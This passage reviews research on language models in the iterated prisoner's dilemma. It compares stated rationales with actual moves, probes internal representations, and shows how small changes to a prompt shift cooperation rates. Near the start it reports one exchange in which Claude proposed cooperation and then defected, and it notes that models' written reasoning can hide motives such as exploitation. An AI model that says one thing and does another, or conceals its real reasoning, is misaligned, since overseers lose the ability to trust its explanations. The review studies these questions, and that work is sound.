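Promises to the other player are a separate case because a player may break them on purpose. In one exchange in *From Apology to Action* (2026), Claude proposed mutual cooperation in the next round, then defected while the other player cooperated. In other exchanges, Gemini and GPT-5.5 sent conciliatory messages and then cooperated. In another, Claude described mutual defection as cooperation, which looks more like confusion about the moves than deceit. These are selected exchanges, so they show that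 a model's words and moves can differ, but not how often they do.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the rationales in their tournaments are part of how the models decide. Their best evidence comes from mistakes. Just after its opponent defected, an OpenAI model wrote that both players had always cooperated, and then it cooperated. They argue that the model would more likely have defected if it had chosen its move from the real history and invented a reason afterwards. That is plausible, but a model already leaning towards cooperation could also have written a false history to match. The same models sometimes cooperated after being exploited even when their rationales contained no such mistake.

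### Following one model's reasoning sentence by sentence

A written rationale shows only what the model put into words. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) measured how a model's representation of its opponent changed as it reasoned. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open model that writes long reasoning before it answers. The model played 250 games of thirty rounds, 50 each against ALLC, ALLD, TFT, GRIM and a player that cooperated at random half the time. The prompt stated the usual payoffs and a 70% chance of another round, and it included the previous ten rounds of play.

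The researchers split each piece of reasoning into sentences. After each sentence, they cut the reasoning off and asked the model two multiple-choice questions, which of the five types its opponent was and whether it would cooperate or defect. They recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers instead of a written reply. The table shows these probabilities before any reasoning and after all of it.

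| Opponent | Correct type, before | Correct type, after | Probability of best move, before | Probability of best move, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| ALLD | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| GRIM | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| TFT | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

The results for ALLC and TFT show how similar moves can have different explanations. Against ALLC, the model began to defect after working out that its opponent always cooperated. In one game it cooperated for seven rounds, then defected from round eight on. ALLC had never defected, so this was exploitation. Against TFT, the model also defected more and more, but the read-outs increasingly identified TFT as ALLD, so the model seems to have been protecting itself against an opponent it had misjudged.

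The mistake against TFT substantially lowered the model's expected score. After mutual defection, returning to cooperation loses one point in the next round but then restores mutual cooperation, for an expected total of 0.7 × 10 = 7 points. Defecting forever yields an expected 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The mistake is understandable because ten visible rounds of mutual defection fit TFT, GRIM and ALLD equally well. But in 95% of the rounds against TFT that ended with the wrong type, the right one had appeared earlier in the reasoning.

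Tirapongprasert and colleagues report how strongly the read-outs favoured the best move, but not how accurately they predicted the move the model went on to make. Changes in the model's belief about its opponent predicted later changes in its leaning towards a move better than changes in the leaning predicted later changes in the belief. The belief settled 29% of the way through the reasoning against ALLD and 88% of the way through against TFT, while the choice of move typically settled only at 98%. This counts against the idea that the model had decided before it started writing. However, the question offered the model five named types, and it may not have been thinking in those terms before it was asked.

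#### Words beneath the text

The researchers also used the Jacobian lens, a method for estimating which words the activity in a model's middle layers makes it more likely to write. In 71% of rounds, the lens showed words related to punishment that never appeared in the written reasoning. For words related to exploitation, the figure was 74%. In one round against TFT, the lens showed "exploit" 605 tokens (words or pieces of words) before the model wrote it.

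Punishment words in a model's reasoning don't reliably reveal its motive, because they may reflect fear of retaliation as easily as a wish to retaliate. In the round against TFT, the model was worried that its opponent would exploit it. Punishment words also appeared in an average of 59% of the segments of reasoning against ALLC, an opponent that had done nothing to punish.

#### Tests of cause

The study's only intervention was to remove sentences from the reasoning. Removing one could sharply change the probabilities of later text, so at least some sentences affected the reasoning that followed. The researchers did not test whether changing the model's internal representation of its opponent would change the model's move, and they leave such a test to future work.

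Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, intervened on a model's internal activity. In Llama 3 8B, they isolated one component of the activity in a middle layer and set it to different values. As they raised it, the probability of cooperating climbed steadily from 0 to 92.5%. This is much stronger evidence of cause than a correlation between the model's words and its moves. But the component only controls how likely the model is to cooperate, and doesn't show whether a defection is punishment or exploitation. When they repeated the extraction on new prompts, they got a different component that had little effect, so the method doesn't reliably find the component that controls cooperation.

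A researcher who correctly reads a model's internal belief could still predict the wrong move, because the model may not act optimally on that belief. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied games with hidden information and found that models' internal representations were more accurate than their verbal reports. Acting optimally on the beliefs decoded from those representations would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games.

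### Predicting moves in new situations

A stated strategy earns trust if it helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, built a test on this idea, though not for games. Other models saw a model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to a similar one, first without its explanation and then with it. The score is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes:

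(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The score is the share of prediction errors that explanations remove, so a rise in accuracy from 70% to 85% scores 0.15/0.30, or 50%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases in health, business and ethics, explanations removed 11% to 37% of errors. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 said it had based its choice on a principle of not taking active measures, but it took an active measure when the researchers swapped the sexes of the people at risk.

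In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival explanations must predict different moves in the new situations, so long runs of mutual cooperation can't be used. The table compares a player who punishes an opponent's defection forever with one who defects only while the opponent doesn't retaliate.

| What the opponent has done | Punisher's next move | Exploiter's next move |
|---|---|---|
| Defected once, then always cooperated | D | D |
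| Never defected, even after the player defected by accident | C | D |
| Defected once, then answered each of the player's defections with another | D | C |

The top row is the test that GPT-4 faced, and it can't separate the two, but the other rows can. A researcher would ask the model for its rule before showing it these histories. The rule would need enough detail to determine its move in each one, such as "I play tit-for-tat" rather than "I value trust".

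Turning the rule into a program would stop the researcher from bending it to fit the answers. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), models describe a strategy in words and then write it as code that can respond to any history. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, also had models generate strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, and found that the cooperative and neutral ones broadly followed TFT. Running such a program on the same histories as the model that wrote it would show how often the stated rule matches the model's moves.

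The rule should also predict better than two simpler sources, the best strategy fitted to the model's earlier moves and a different model's explanation of those moves. Asking for the rule is useful only if it improves on the fitted strategy, and the other model would also have been trained on text about TFT. Mayne and colleagues found that models' own explanations predicted better than those of other models, even stronger ones, but this may not carry over to games.

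A stated rule could describe a model's moves accurately and still have no effect on them, just as people can describe their habits accurately without consulting the description when they act. A researcher could test for an effect by editing the reasoning just before the move. If the model is about to defect after concluding that its opponent always cooperates, the researcher could replace that conclusion with evidence that the opponent retaliates. An exploiter whose reasoning guides its moves should then cooperate.

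## How prompts, framing and model generation change the result

A strategy that fits a model's moves under one prompt may not fit them under another. In Pal and colleagues' study, for example, Llama 3.3 70B's answers switched from generous TFT to GRIM once the prompt stated a stopping probability. In Affonso's games, the same model cooperated 14.3% of the time after the opponent had cooperated and 22.2% after the opponent had defected, which fits neither strategy. The two studies differed in temperature, wording, length of history and choice of games, so we can't tell from them which difference mattered.

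A researcher can check whether a strategy belongs to the model by keeping the payoffs, opponent and ending fixed, changing only how the prompt presents them, and estimating the strategy again. Using different letters for the moves or a different layout shouldn't affect a stable player. But a model that defects more when the prompt gives it a new goal, such as exploiting the other player, may simply be following the instruction.

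### Nine added sentences

Pal and colleagues repeated their direct questions, adding one of nine sentences to the prompt each time. They ran 50 trials of each situation. The table shows the strategy closest to each model's answers.

| Added sentence | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Forgiver | Between GRIM and WSLS | GRIM | Between WSLS and Forgiver | Generous TFT |
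| An instruction to outscore the other player | ALLD | ALLD | ALLD | ALLD | GRIM |
| An instruction to take full advantage of the other player | ALLD | ALLD | ALLD | Nearly ALLD | Nearly ALLD |
| "Maximize your own number of points" | ALLD | Nearly ALLD | Nearly ALLD | Close to WSLS | GRIM |
| "Think about winning" | ALLD | Nearly ALLD | ALLD | Between GRIM and WSLS | GRIM |
| "Play like a pro" | WSLS | Between GRIM and WSLS | Close to GRIM | Between WSLS and Forgiver | GRIM |
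| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit" | ALLC | Forgiver | ALLC | Between Forgiver and ALLC | Forgiver |
| "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare" | Forgiver | Close to ALLC | Between Forgiver and ALLC | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Think about fair outcomes" | Forgiver | Close to ALLC | Forgiver | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Be a saint" | ALLC | ALLC | ALLC | ALLC | Forgiver |

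The sentence about maximizing points is the most informative because it adds so little to the original prompt, which already told the model that its final reward was the total number of points it accumulated. Yet with the extra sentence, Claude went from opening with cooperation in all 50 trials to doing so in none. Two copies of Claude would then each earn 1 point a round instead of 3.

The prompts in *Nicer Than Humans*, *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* and *Algorithmic Cooperation* all gave the model the goal of scoring or earning as much as possible, while Pal and colleagues' basic prompt did not. That difference alone could make a model look harsher in one study than in another.

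The instruction "Play like a pro" has no obvious strategic meaning, but it made the two models that had cooperated most often after DC much less forgiving. Claude's cooperation after DC fell from 50 trials to 5, and Llama's from 49 to none.

Adding a sentence to the prompt also changed which models cooperated most often after CD. Without an added sentence, only Llama ever cooperated immediately after CD. Under "Be a saint", every model except Llama did so at least once. Under "Think about fair outcomes", Gemini cooperated after CD in 48 trials, and no other model did so in more than 3.

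Defection after CD was the most consistent response. Every model defected after CD in every trial when the prompt had no added sentence, any of the four competitive sentences or "Play like a pro", except for 13 trials in which Llama cooperated under the basic prompt. A model playing ALLD defects whatever its opponent does, so its defection after CD isn't retaliation.

### "Fair" and "selfish" GPT-4

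In an early study, *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, Guo (2023) changed GPT-4's character instead of its goal by telling it to pretend to be a human who cared about maximizing payoff, thinking strategically and either fairness or selfishness. Each game lasted five rounds, with payoffs of 300, 200, 100 and 0 dollars, and the players gave their reasoning before each move. Guo ran 100 games for each pairing at a temperature of 1.

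Pairs of fair players cooperated 99.4% of the time, and pairs of selfish players 9.1%. In mixed pairs the overall rate was 18.9%, because the fair player stopped cooperating after its partner defected. The table shows how often each type cooperated after each outcome.

| Last round | Selfish GPT-4 | Fair GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| CC | 62.9% | 99.4% |
| CD | 5.2% | 2.3% |
| DC | 10.4% | 75.0% |
| DD | 8.9% | 5.7% |

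The fair player resembled TFT and usually resumed cooperation once the opponent did, although the standard error of 7 points implies only about 36 such cases. Neither player readily returned to cooperation after mutual defection. Mentioning fairness therefore changed one kind of forgiveness and had almost no effect on the others.

In Pal and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, all five models cooperated in all 50 trials after DD when the prompt mentioned fair outcomes. The newer models may be more forgiving, but Guo's game also had a known end after five rounds, which left players little time to benefit from returning to cooperation.

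### One persona in three layouts

Changing a prompt's layout seems to matter less than changing the character the model is told to play. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* by giving models the persona of a strategic player who maximizes long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit and stays competitive. They wrote the persona as prose, as a bulleted list or as a table. In separate tests, they varied the description of the game and the layout of its history.

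The same researchers extended the analysis in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, so it isn't an independent replication of the first paper. Both papers test the same four models with the usual payoffs, in 30 ten-round games per condition. The largest drop for GPT-5.2 is 76 points in one paper and 75 in the other.

The table shows how much cooperation changed, in percentage points, in the later paper's games between two copies of a model. An asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant.

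| Change in the prompt | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona: prose to list | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| Persona: prose to table | −1.2* | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |
| Game: standard to moral wording | +19.3 | +0.8* | −9.0* | +2.2 |
| Game: standard to risk wording | +4.7* | +3.3 | −7.5* | −6.7 |
| History: largest change, either direction | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |

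GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time when the persona was written as prose, but only 23.0% when it was written as a list. Wording alone can't explain the drop. The list's wording differs slightly from the prose, for example by giving "Stay strategic and competitive" its own line, but the table contains the same phrase, and GPT-5.2 still cooperated 97% of the time with the table.

The risk wording is less neutral than it appears, because it describes cooperation as safer and defection as riskier even though a cooperator can get 0 and a defector always gets at least 1. A model that relied on this description instead of the payoffs would misjudge the game.

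#### Whether the ranking survived

Switching the layout from prose to a list almost certainly changed how the models ranked by cooperation. GPT-5.2's cooperation rate fell 74 percentage points relative to DeepSeek's, so GPT-5.2 could have stayed ahead only if DeepSeek cooperated less than a quarter of the time. DeepSeek's payoffs suggest that it mostly cooperated. It defected about eight more times in 600 moves with the list, and each extra defection lowered the pair's combined payoff by about one point. That is the drop when a defection breaks mutual cooperation, whereas defecting against a player who is already defecting lowers the combined payoff by three points.

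GPT-5.2 cooperated more than Claude Haiku in both layouts, so this comparison did not reverse. Haiku's drops imply that its cooperation rate was at most 22.3% with the list and 85.7% with the table.

#### Unexplained differences between the tests

GPT-5.2's results in the persona and moral-wording tests are hard to reconcile. In the persona test, it cooperated 98.2% of the time with the prose persona. The moral-wording test used the same persona, but the moral wording raised cooperation by 19.3 points, so the rate with the standard wording can't have been above 80.7%. Either something else in the set-up differed or the model's behaviour changed between the tests.

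In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, switching from prose to a list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against tit-for-tat, always-cooperate, always-defect and random players, and by 75 points against a copy of itself. Claude's and Gemini's cooperation also changed more against copies of themselves, while DeepSeek's changed less. Retaliation could explain the larger changes against copies, because an always-cooperate player keeps cooperating after an extra defection, but a player who retaliates may not, which can end cooperation for the rest of the game.

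The prompts may also be part of the explanation. Ye and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points a round more against ALLC with the table persona than with the prose one. Payoffs against ALLC range from 3 for constant cooperation to 5 for constant defection, so GPT-5.2 must have practically always cooperated with the prose persona and practically always defected with the table. A model that always opened with defection against ALLC should also open that way against a copy of itself, since round one has no history. That would limit its cooperation to 90%, but the later paper reports 97%. The two kinds of game, or the two papers, must have differed in more than the opponent.

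Neither paper fits strategies to the moves, so GPT-5.2's drop to 23% cooperation could mean that it defected first more often, forgave less, or both. The software also recorded a defection whenever it couldn't read an answer after one retry, so a layout that produced more unreadable answers would make a model look less cooperative.

### Developers and generations

Affonso compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The cooperation rates come from ten of those games, four of which are versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The others include public goods and shared resource games. Prompts announced the number of rounds and used neutral letters, which were chosen and ordered at random.

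| Product line | Cooperation, from older to newer models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, mini | GPT-4o 50.3%, GPT-4.1 38.5%, GPT-5 6.3% |
| OpenAI, nano | GPT-4.1 15.1%, GPT-5 1.5% |
| OpenAI, larger models | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | Claude 4.5 69.0%, Claude 4.6 70.9% |
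| Anthropic, Opus | Claude 4.5 70.4%, Claude 4.6 71.5% |

Affonso emphasises that cooperation fell across OpenAI's generations and rose across Google's. That holds for the small OpenAI models and for Google's Flash models. Among the larger OpenAI models, cooperation fell and then recovered, and it dropped from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. (Affonso also warns that replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would bring 33 times as much defection. Defection actually rose from about 50% to 94%, less than double.)

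Average cooperation rates differ by developer, at 55% for Anthropic, 32% for Google and 28% for OpenAI. Affonso calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation, but rates for OpenAI's models range from 1.5% to 53.7%, so the developer is often of little use in predicting how much a particular model cooperates.

The averages also mix two experiments. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played one another and a set of fixed strategies, with five trials of each combination. Nine frontier models played only the fixed strategies, with one trial each. This affects the comparison between Anthropic's cheaper Haiku models, which cooperated about 40% of the time, and its frontier models, which cooperated about 70% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5's opponent had defected in the previous round before half of its moves, compared with 28% for Claude Opus 4.6. If Haiku had faced the same mix of cooperation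 and defection as Opus and responded at its own rates, it would have cooperated about 51% of the time after round one, compared with its actual 37% and Opus's 68%. By this rough estimate, the opponents account for nearly half the gap between the two models.

A sentence in the prompt can also affect successive models differently. Pal and colleagues note that, in Akata and colleagues' supplementary tests, GPT-4 defected in every round when the prompt stated a probability of the game ending. GPT-4o cooperated in the first round of all 50 trials at every probability Pal and colleagues tried.

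#### After an opponent defects

Affonso also measured how often models cooperated after each of the opponent's moves.

| Model | After opponent cooperated | After opponent defected | Affonso's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | Grudge-holder |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | Grudge-holder |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | Strict reciprocator |
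| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | Moderate reciprocator |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7% | 22.8% | Moderate reciprocator |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | Anti-reciprocator |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Unconditional defector |

Models that cooperate more don't always forgive more. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated twice as often overall as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but after an opponent's defection it cooperated only 0.3% of the time, compared with 11.1% for the older model. Among OpenAI's mini models, both rates fell.

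The distinction between strict reciprocators and grudge-holders is much weaker. Affonso likens the first group to TFT and the second to GRIM, but those strategies differ only when the opponent returns to cooperation, a case this measure doesn't isolate. The counts are also small, with Claude Opus 4.6 cooperating after about 8 of 179 defections and Gemini 3 Pro after about 5 of 181. GPT-4.1 meets Affonso's criteria for a grudge-holder but is listed as a strict reciprocator.

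Gemini 3 Pro's lower rate after cooperation is partly due to its defections at the end of the game. It cooperated 54% of the time in round nine and never in round ten, the last round, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. Without that round, Gemini's rate after cooperation would rise from 77.5% to about 87%.

Affonso planned to vary cover stories, goals and personality prompts but did not do so on a large scale. The differences between developers and generations were therefore measured with essentially one prompt design, and Pal and colleagues show how much adding a single sentence can change the results. None of these studies estimates a strategy for a model released in the second half of 2026.

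### A procedure for checking a strategy

A fixed number of games is more useful when the researcher spreads it over many prompts. Suppose a model returns to cooperation half the time on average, but its rate varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. With P prompts and R games on each, the standard error of the average is

√(0.09/P + 0.16/(PR))

The first term comes from differences between prompts, and the second comes from chance within each prompt. With 200 games in total, the standard error is 21 points if the games are split evenly across two prompts and 7 points if they are split evenly across twenty.

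1. Write a basic prompt with no persona or added goal. Choose an opponent that defects after a period of cooperation, then cooperates again and can punish.
2. Make about twenty versions that keep the same meaning. Vary the letters, their order, the wording of the rules and the layout of the history. Play at least ten games with each, at a temperature above 0. If the prompt needs a persona, vary its layout too.
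3. Test changes of meaning separately, such as a goal of maximizing points, a mention of fairness, a warning about mistakes or a known final round. Play about 100 games under each, spread over several versions. For a yes-or-no result near 50%, comparing two sets of 100 independent games gives a margin of about 14 points either way, while two sets of 30 give about 25.
4. Estimate the strategy for each version as well as for all of them together. Publish the prompts, model version, temperature, number of unreadable answers and number of cases behind each probability.
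5. Repeat the test on other models before making a claim about language models in general, as Ye and colleagues recommend, and on each new version of a model.

Pal and colleagues report that Huynh and colleagues found that the apparent strategy also depended on the payoff scale and the prompt's language.

If the strategy changes, how to report the result depends on the cause. Ye and colleagues distinguish changes that are relevant to a claim from those that are not. When a new goal or ending changes the strategy, the researcher can state the conditions under which each result holds. When a new layout or pair of letters changes it, the researcher should report the range of results rather than attribute one strategy to the model.

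It also helps to report which responses changed, because a new strategy label can hide how much stayed the same. In Pal and colleagues' tests, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 defected after CD except under "do not exploit" and "be a saint", and opened with cooperation except under the four competitive sentences. It cooperated after DC with the basic prompt and the four cooperative sentences, but rarely or never with the other five.
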